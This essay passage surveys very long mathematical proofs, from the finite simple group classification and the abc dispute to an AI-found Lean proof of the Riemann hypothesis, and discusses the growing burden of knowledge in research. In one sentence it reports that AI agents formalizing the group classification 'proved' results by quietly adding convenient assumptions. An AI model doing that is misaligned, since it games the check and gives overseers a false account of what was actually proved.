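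Thurston was also defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration (2026)* points out that people who quote his essay often forget that he wrote it in response to an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of mathematics announced without a full proof. Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, praised the essay but still thought the written record had to contain reliable proofs. The history of the longest proof in mathematics supports both sides.

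### Fifteen thousand pages about symmetry

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row has the same result as a single member of the collection, and every member has one that undoes it. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Mathematicians can build all other finite groups from the finite simple groups, somewhat as they can build whole numbers from primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them, made up of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ members.

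Most of the work went into proving that nothing is missing from the list. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Ronald Solomon, one of those mathematicians, told the magazine Plus that a new element would not embarrass chemists, because they never claimed to have proved that their table was complete. Group theorists have made that claim about their list.

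Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort to classify the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but nobody had finished the case of the "quasithin" groups, which are small in a certain technical sense. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of several hundred pages on them but never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *FormaTheoria* that Koichiro Harada and Solomon later repaired another omitted case.

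The mistake lasted because each specialist had to rely on the others. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck throughout mathematics, since no researcher can personally check every result they use. The problem is especially severe for the classification because its proof was never surveyable in practice, meaning that no single competent person could read through and check it.

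In the 1980s Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began a second-generation proof, which reorganizes the argument into one series of books and which they hoped to shorten to about 5,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the series remains unfinished after many volumes. In 2015 the journalist Stephen Ornes described a race to complete it while the people who understood the first proof were still alive. If Thurston was right that much of what mathematicians know is in their heads and not in their papers, it was reasonable to worry about losing these people. A young mathematician could have all 500 articles and still not know which arguments matter most or which errors every specialist corrects without comment.

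Events in October 2026 showed how much those specialists could still add. Axiom, an AI company, used dozens of AI agents to rewrite the entire first-generation proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. It also revealed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many small errors.

The worst flaw was in John Walter's 1986 proof of a result called the unbalanced group theorem. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always led to groups in the same family, and the agents found a counterexample. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but Walter's proof was flawed. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), says that Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and that the key idea for a new route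 came from a theory Solomon proposed in 1976. The repair filled a 35-page paper, although Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter repair.

So the written proof had been wrong for 40 years, but the theorem was still true. The specialists' broad understanding seems to have been more reliable than parts of their written proofs, as it was with Wiles. But they had no way to know this in advance, and Jaffe and Quinn could fairly reply that somebody still had to find the error.

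The Lean version of the proof is no easier to survey. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need about 500 days to finish it. Lean checks the steps, so nobody has to read them all, but someone does have to check that the final statement means what it should. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 5,600 lines of definitions matter for this, including definitions of the sporadic groups, and that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked those carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that the agents managed to prove it. This is good evidence, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

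### Four colours and a pile of oranges

The longest part of a proof can also be a calculation that nobody did by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some map needs five colours, and took the smallest such map. It can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving the fourth for the restored country.

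Appel and Haken looked for arrangements of countries that allow a similar, though more complicated, reduction. They found more than 1,800 and proved that every map must contain at least one of them, so there can't be a smallest counterexample. Confirming that the reductions work took over a thousand hours of computer time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought that mathematicians had always required proofs to be surveyable, and nobody could survey the computer's part. To illustrate the problem, he imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, whose results become too long for the others to check. They start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought Appel and Haken's appeal to a computer had the same form. The computer might well be more trustworthy than Simon, but the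 reasons for trusting it come from experience with machines, and so knowledge of the theorem would rest partly on experiment. (Mathematicians now also have proofs found with AI to check and understand, including the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.)

Paul Teller replied that surveyability affects how well people can check a proof, not whether it is one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians who calculate by hand also rely on experience, since they must trust their own arithmetic and memory. These replies are convincing, and the classification strengthens them. Mathematicians wrote nearly all of it without computers, yet a mathematician who cites it relies on the testimony of a hundred other people.

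In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, consisting of some 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of programs and data. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. A panel of 12 referees worked on the proof for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005.

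Hales wanted the missing one percent of certainty, so he organized a project called Flyspeck to write the whole proof, including the calculations, in formal languages similar to Lean. Nie and colleagues estimate that the project took about 20 work-years between 2003 and 2014 and produced about 500,000 lines. Georges Gonthier had completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, using other mathematicians' shorter argument, which involved 633 arrangements.

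A formal proof replaces trust in many special-purpose programs with trust in one small program, called a kernel, which checks every step. Thousands of other proofs test the same kernel. It can still contain mistakes, and Buzzard notes that Lean's kernel has had a bug, so Tymoczko's point about experience still holds, though less strongly. But formal proofs don't resolve the other complaint. Thurston thought that few people had really doubted the four colour theorem and that the controversy came from a wish to understand it, and nobody can retell those 633 cases as a reason why the answer is four and not five.

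### A proof in a private vocabulary

Specialists agree that the classification of finite simple groups is correct and that Hales was right about the densest way to stack spheres, but they disagree about whether anyone has proved the abc conjecture.

The conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c, where a and b have no common factor. Let d be the product of the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c, using each prime once. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330, much larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is smaller than c. Such exceptions are rare, though there are infinitely many. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, gives the exact statement: for every ε greater than zero, only finitely many cases have

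c > d^(1+ε).

With ε = 0.1, the sum 1 + 8 = 9 is still an exception, because 6^1.1 is about 7.2. The sum 5 + 27 = 32 is no longer an exception, because its d is 30 and 30^1.1 is about 42.

This apparently minor statement would have large consequences. Suppose, for example, that c were always less than d². If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ had a solution, its d would be at most a × b × c, which is less than c³. Then cⁿ would be less than c⁶, so these few lines would prove that there are no solutions when n is 6 or more.

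In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling over 500 pages that he said proved the conjecture. They set out his inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory III*, Mochizuki (2018) describes the theory's central object, the "log-theta-lattice", as a two-dimensional diagram of miniature models of ordinary number theory, which he calls "Hodge theaters". Most of these terms were new to number theorists, and the papers draw on about twenty years of Mochizuki's earlier work.

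The strategy is easier to describe than the details. Raising numbers to a power respects multiplication but not addition: (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and joins them by a power map, so that they share multiplication but not addition. He then tries to describe the addition of one copy from within the other, accepting some blurring. Each abc sum has an associated curve, with a size called its height, h. According to Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, the outcome is that multiplying the height by a large number N changes it only by a limited error. If E is that error, then

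N × h ≤ h + E, so h ≤ E/(N − 1).

The height therefore can't be very large, and c can't be very large compared with d. This is a simplified version of the argument, but it shows why the whole argument depends on how big E is. The inequality it relies on is Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 had a gap that no small change could fix. They argued that the many copies in the theory were interchangeable for this purpose, and that keeping track of the scale on each copy would require so much blurring that the inequality became trivial. In the cartoon, E would have to be at least (N − 1) × h, leaving only h ≤ h.

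Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified away the idea they were supposed to be judging. He thinks the copies must stay distinct, because the power map matches their multiplication but not their addition. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory*, Mochizuki (2021) calls people who treat the copies as the same the "redundant copies school". Simplifying an argument can break it, but Scholze and Stix had named the step they thought failed, and Mochizuki's long replies have not persuaded many people outside his circle that keeping the copies distinct makes that step work.

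The four papers appeared in March 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's institute. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish them. Publication changed few minds about whether the proof is correct, although it normally settles that question. O'Neil had written in 2012 that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that the burden is on its author. The reference site nLab still lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture.

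Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, has tried to build the theory on other foundations. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) finds a gap in an earlier theorem that Mochizuki relied on, because the theorem gives no way to exhibit many distinct copies. Joshi says his own theory supplies them and includes Mochizuki's as a special case. He might have mediated between the two sides, but Mochizuki dismissed his papers scathingly in 2024, and Scholze did not accept his argument either.

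Supporters and sceptics might both accept a computer check of the proof. In March 2026 the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan announced the LANA Project, which aims to check IUT in Lean. Mochizuki and several colleagues are separately formalizing IUT in Lean. In April he said they were early in the first of five planned stages, which covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Their code was still a skeleton and not ready for release. He considers the logic of IUT simple and sees Lean more as a way to communicate the theory than to test it.

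Finishing the first stage might settle very little, because Lean accepts a correct deduction even from an unproved assumption. Early in Axiom's own project, agents "proved" results by quietly adding convenient assumptions, and 机器之心 reports that the company had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. Mochizuki's skeleton could likewise assume that the blurring is small enough, which is the point that Scholze and Stix dispute.

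If Lean accepted a complete proof of the abc conjecture with no extra assumptions, nobody would need to know what a Hodge theater was to believe the result. The conjecture mentions only whole numbers, primes and powers, so its statement fits in a few lines that any number theorist could check. To trust the classification, by contrast, somebody has to check thousands of lines defining the groups on the list.

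### Long proofs and new concepts

| Result | Original proof | Concepts new to specialists | Complete formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | Over 1,800 arrangements, checked by computer | Few | 2005 |
| Kepler conjecture | About 250 pages, plus programs and data | Few | 2014 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | Many, added over decades | 2026 |
| abc conjecture (disputed) | Over 500 pages | Many, all at once | None as of April 2026 |

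Mochizuki's papers are about a thirtieth of the length of the classification, so length can't be the main reason that so few people follow them. No single person surveys the whole of a long proof, but if it is built from familiar concepts, a community can divide it up. One person can judge the part on quasithin groups, for example, without mastering the rest. People who divide a proof this way still miss some errors where the parts meet.

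New concepts are harder to divide among readers, because every reader has to learn them before judging any part of the work. Kuhn's historian similarly has to learn a second language before she can tell which of Priestley's sentences are about oxygen. Yet mathematicians regularly learn new concepts to judge a proof. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted short, difficult papers that proved Thurston's main conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. He lectured on them and answered questions, and by 2006 other mathematicians had written several book-length accounts.

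Good new concepts also tend to make proofs shorter. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that the hard part of one of his best theorems was finding the right definitions, after which the proof took only a few pages. Other mathematicians then used his definitions for their own purposes. This is a useful sign that a new concept works, because people can see what it does for them before reading everything behind it.

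IUT has largely lacked such early rewards. Mochizuki has also declined to travel abroad to lecture on it, which cut off the informal contact that Thurston thought mattered most. Mochizuki himself describes a vicious circle in which people won't study the papers without a clear summary that gives them confidence, but, he thinks, can't properly understand a summary without studying the papers. Thurston's account explains how a correct theory could get stuck this way, but it fits a mistaken theory just as well, since nobody can pass on an understanding of a step that doesn't work. A number theorist who is still baffled by Corollary 3.12 after a year with the papers can't tell from her confusion whether the theory is correct.

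## The machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the effort to understand it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a readable paper. Number theorists knew within a day that it was correct, but nobody could explain it.

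### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below one million, it predicts about 78,628 primes, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, calls this the best possible limit on the error.

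Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

At s = 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dunn (2026) explains the link to primes in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − p^(−s)), one for each prime p, gives the same total, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

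Riemann let s be a complex number, which is a point on a plane whose real part is its horizontal position. The sum has a definite total only when the real part is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, except for the point s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2.

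Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.5 produces a wave that grows like x^0.5, the square root of x. A real part of 0.6 would make the wave grow faster and the errors much larger.

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These functions carry information about particular kinds of primes, such as those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

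### What the Lean check established

Alpöge used his own knowledge of number theory to guide Claude through repeated attempts at a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this approach with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, almost all of which came from a simple prompt. By Alpöge's account, though, he could no longer keep up with Claude near the end, and he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

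He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof on 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

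1. The formal statement means what it should. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison programs.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checkers written by different people. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

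The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out hidden assumptions like those Axiom had to delete from its work on the finite simple groups. The statement is also much easier to check than the statement of the classification.

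The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem, and anyone with enough computing power can confirm this without trusting Alpöge or Claude. But a checker shows only that each step follows from earlier ones, not which steps matter or why the argument works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### How the argument works

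Mathematicians began by mapping the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map that shows each file as a rectangle. Two of the files contain the statements and the final step, which draws on the other 175,185. The longest chain of files, each building on the one before, has 203 links. A program also labeled each file with a likely area of mathematics, but the labels matched a language model's reading only about half the time, so the map is more useful for finding a file than for learning its subject.

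Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and finds one hard estimate among them. The estimate limits how far a combination of weighted prime counts can exceed its expected size. This limit is only slightly higher than the square root of x, and it must hold for every x in certain ranges, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2). There must be such ranges arbitrarily far out. If Y is 10,000, for example, the range ends at one million.

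The rest of the argument uses methods that number theorists know well. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. Its wave would reach a height of roughly x^0.6. When x is 10^100, that height is about 10^60, while the ceiling is not far above 10^50. The wave would eventually exceed the ceiling, so there is no such zero. The same reasoning excludes every real part above 1/2. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

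The hard part is proving the ceiling. Alpöge traces the strategy to Sergei Stepanov, who found a new proof of a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov limited the number of points in a set by finding a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point in the set, the set has at most ten points.

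Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts as a substitute. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. To count the primes up to x, their proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts, or about a thousand when x is one million. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length and expected the length to astonish other mathematicians.

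### New concepts or old ones

Specialists recognized most of the ingredients. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist at Jean Monnet University, wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had a similar first impression. He thought the proof drew on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with automorphic forms. Both men were reacting on the day of the release, before either had time to study the argument closely.

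On present evidence, the proof combines existing concepts in a new way and at great length. A specialist in automorphic forms already knows what a theta lift is, even if she has never seen a thousand of them in a row, so she can start work on one part of the proof immediately. Readers of Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture, by contrast, must first learn a vocabulary he invented.

The combination may still lead to new concepts. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related functions, so the central idea is useful beyond the original problem, though the extension depends for now on three published theorems. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the subject, and he takes any serious difficulty as a sign that they have set the problem up badly. If he is right, the concept most important to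 the proof may still be undefined.

### From 17 million lines to a few pages

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with the help of AI models. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which plays the role of the ceiling, and two smaller estimates, which he proves from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which he proves outright. The Lean code covers these hypotheses, so they aren't gaps in the proof, but a reader of the guide still has to rely on the code for them.

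Meanwhile, others were shortening the code. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter rewrite in two editions. Rubinstein confirmed that the rewrite proves exactly the same five theorems. By 26 November the Lean community had cut the original by about a fifth.

| Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | About 17 million |
| Original after community trimming | 13.7 million |
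| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 or 478,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 |

Rubinstein and McBurnett give the lower figure for the readable edition. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, gives the higher figure for the version the Lean community imported. They may have counted different files, but both figures are a tiny fraction of the original.

The shortening then stalled, and Dehaye found that after two days and more than 2,000 further changes, the readable edition still had about 480,000 lines. He suspects that only a larger step, not more small edits, would make it much shorter. He also points out that the argument relies on a positive number that it never calculates. The theorem requires only that such a number exists, but a number theorist would probably like to know its value.

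On 2 December, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gave a short derivation that builds on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It replaces the ceiling at every point of a long stretch with an upper bound on an average, using values at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The sum involves only inert primes, which can't be factored even in a certain larger number system. For example, among numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, 7 is inert but 5 is not, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i).

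Holtz also identifies the missing step, a bound on the contributions from individual primes. Number theorists often split a quantity into these contributions, called the finite places, and a contribution from ordinary size, called the infinite place. Holtz simplifies the remaining estimate but does not derive the necessary bound on the contributions from the finite places, some of which may be positive and some negative. A number theorist can now read why the Riemann hypothesis follows from a bound on a sum over primes, but there is not yet a complete human account of why the bound holds.

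Mathematicians are also explaining the proof to one another in person, which Thurston thought was the main way they pass on understanding. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

### Generating and digesting proofs

Tao had warned a few months earlier that people might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) distinguishes finding and verifying a proof from digesting it. Mathematicians digest a proof by writing a clear account of it, absorbing its ideas into their own work, and eventually giving the theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof" in textbooks. Tao considers this last stage the most valuable. AI has greatly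 sped up finding and verifying proofs, so he expects undigested ones to pile up.

AI can also help people understand proofs, as the guides and the shorter code show. But Tao warns that it often explains trivial points at length and new ideas too briefly. A proof can also be so polished that readers can't tell which parts were difficult. In a human paper, an awkward passage or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author had trouble. Struggling through such papers helped Tao learn how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought.

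Correct Lean code also doesn't guarantee that an AI-written guide to the proof is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. Anyone relying on Rubinstein's guide, or on the 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola produced with Claude, still has to check the prose.

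Tao thinks people should regard a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. Mathematicians value proofs because they give a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since a reader can in principle check the argument alone. De Toffoli and Duede think the AI proofs have not given people the insight that a proof should.

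This describes well what mathematicians want, but it is a poor test of whether they have a proof. De Toffoli and Duede themselves give the standard explanation that readable proofs can be trusted because someone could in principle formalize them. On that explanation, a complete formal proof is at least as trustworthy, because the formalization has already been done. It also depends less on testimony than the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups did, because a sceptic can run the checkers herself instead of trusting a hundred specialists.

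A readable argument can also fail to be a proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo had tried to prove the same generalized hypothesis without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. According to McBurnett, they also showed that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

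Mathematicians can use the theorem without understanding its proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev conjectured that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 outweigh those leaving remainder 1, if a certain formula gives larger primes less weight. (Below 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second.) Later mathematicians showed that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one L-function, so Chebyshev's conjecture is now known to be true. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli 2026) uses the same case of the hypothesis to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another. Results like these need only the theorem's statement. De Toffoli and Duede are right that people hoped to learn more from a proof than that the theorem is true, but it is clearer to say that mathematicians have a proof they do not yet understand than that they have no proof.

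### Length and difficulty

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests judging how hard a proof is to understand partly by its length, but only after accounting for the concepts that reader and author already share. A concept in a shared library takes up no space in the proof. A proof can also be needlessly long because its author never named a recurring pattern. Writing out a 100-line pattern 1,000 times takes 100,000 lines, while defining it once and using one line for each occurrence takes 1,100. Learning a chunk saves space in working memory in much the same way.

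Sernau's compact edition, which appeared within five days, is less than half a percent of the length of Alpöge's original, so nearly all of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary. The length mostly reflected how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof, and was a poor measure of how far the idea lay beyond human understanding.

The shorter proof isn't 200 times easier to understand, though. Sernau's readable edition is at least about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need some of what the compact one omits. On 20 November, the hardest part to explain was the limit on the sum over primes. It still had no complete human account on 2 December, although Holtz had by then reduced much of the rest to a short paper.

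## The growing distance between research and general knowledge

A student who wants to help finish the human account of the Riemann proof first has to learn theta lifts and much other number theory that did not exist in 1960. The economist Benjamin Jones thinks researchers in most fields face the same problem, because every discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn.

### The burden of knowledge

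*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, researchers can train for longer, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. Suppose a field has ten topics, and each takes six months to learn. A researcher can learn the whole field in five years. If the amount to learn about each topic doubles, she needs ten years. If she still stops after five, she knows only five of the topics and needs a partner who knows the others.

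Jones found all of these responses in the records of American inventors. Their average age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, their teams grew by about 17% per decade, and a measure of specialization rose by about 6% per decade. In fields with more to learn, inventors were more specialized and worked in larger teams, but they were hardly any older at their first invention. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field. Few would choose one that required extra years of training for the same pay, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialize instead.

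Each trend has other possible causes. Email makes large teams easier to run, and some papers list "gift" authors, who did little of the work. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found that the average number of authors per paper rose between 2000 and 2024 in all 23 fields they studied. In computer science, it rose from 2.6 to 4.6. When they split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, the average author's yearly output fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. They suspect gift authorship is part of the reason. The burden of knowledge is still the simplest explanation for why age, specialization and team size all rose together.

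More recent data support Jones's claim about teams better than the one about individuals. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, analysed 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37% and the typical paper covered a slightly narrower range of topics. But the range of topics covered by established researchers did not measurably narrow, and if anything widened a little. Twelve years may be too short to detect a trend as slow as the one Jones found.

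Nobel prizes provide a longer record. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) gives the ages at which 525 laureates did their prize-winning work.

| Field | Average age, work before 1905 | Average age, work after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

Few laureates fall into either period, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is statistically reliable in all three fields. About a fifth of the early laureates did their prizewinning work before they were 30, and by the end of the century almost none did. An ageing population doesn't explain the change. In a separate study of laureates and famous inventors, Jones found that those at the end of the century began producing major ideas about eight years later than those at the start, and didn't make up for it by being more productive later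 in life.

### How better theories shorten the road

New knowledge can also reduce the amount people have to learn. Archimedes needed a treatise of 24 propositions to find the area between a parabola and a straight line. A student who knows calculus can find the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 by adding one to the power and dividing by the new power, which gives 1/3. The same rule works for x³ or x¹⁰, where Archimedes would have needed a new argument. Textbook writers have removed the detours and obscure notation of calculus's inventors, so a teenager can learn the basics in a year.

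*Against the Burden of Knowledge* argues, for example, that once Johannes Kepler had replaced circular orbits with ellipses, nobody had to learn Ptolemy's complicated system of circles on circles to make further progress in astronomy. This is true of the astronomers who came after Kepler, but Kepler himself knew the old system very well and spent years testing versions of it.

In physics, the effect was large enough to show up in the ages of Nobel laureates. Jones and Weinberg estimate that the share of prizewinning physics done by age 40 rose from 60% before 1905 to a peak of 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. The peak came soon after the creation of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, and two years later he replaced electron orbits with tables of numbers. Leading physicists, including those who had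 been working for years, also began to cite more recent papers, which suggests that older knowledge had become less useful to everyone. Part of the change came from a shift towards theory, since theorists were about four years younger than experimenters when they did their prizewinning work, but the same rise and fall appears within each group.

Bibliometricians, who study science through publication records, have a measure that nearly captures this effect. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, as though it had made that work unnecessary. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average paper had become much less disruptive since 1945. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which all three co-wrote, lists 105 studies of the question and reports that the large majority found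 a decline.

Critics led by Vincent Holst noticed that a paper whose references are missing from the database looks completely disruptive, because later papers can't be counted as citing predecessors that aren't listed. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation*, almost all of the decline disappears once this is corrected. The critics' *Nature* paper, which the university announced in 2026, has a more cautious title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Park and his co-authors replied that they had rerun the analysis with the critics' data and model. INSEAD, Park's business school, reports that the remaining decline was as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate.

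Some of the decline is probably real, since studies that compare the texts of patents instead of their citations also find a decline. But one study that Wu and colleagues list found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same for sixty years, while the total number of papers grew enormously. If that is right, researchers still produce ideas that make old work unnecessary about as often as they used to, but there is far more work for those ideas to replace.

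Theories that condense many facts into a few principles usually make established material easier to learn, even as knowledge accumulates. But for people trying to reach the frontier, the growing amount to learn has outweighed this benefit over the past century in all three Nobel sciences, with physics between the wars as the main exception. The age at which laureates did their prizewinning work rose most in physics and least in medicine, although medicine might be expected to suffer most because a doctor can't derive thousands of diseases from a few equations. A powerful theory makes the old questions easier, but physicists then move on to harder ones.

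So far, AI has had little measurable effect on the burden. Nee and colleagues found no consistent break from earlier trends after 2022, and recent changes did not clearly differ between subfields that had used AI heavily and those that had not. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. The survey didn't measure whether AI reduced how much they needed to learn before they could contribute.

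### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If researchers have to spend more of their careers learning, each one should discover less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, concluded that this is happening (this Jones is Charles, another economist). They start from the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The density of transistors on computer chips has grown about 35% a year for decades. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that the effective number of researchers behind this growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which implies that research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. In American farming, crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

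Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. The OECD notes that much of the dispute is about whether people should expect a constant amount of research to produce constant percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding about 2,300 in 1971, but it means adding two billion on a chip that already has two billion. Percentage growth doesn't measure the number of ideas, but it is a sensible measure for economists, who want to explain why incomes grow by a certain percentage each year.

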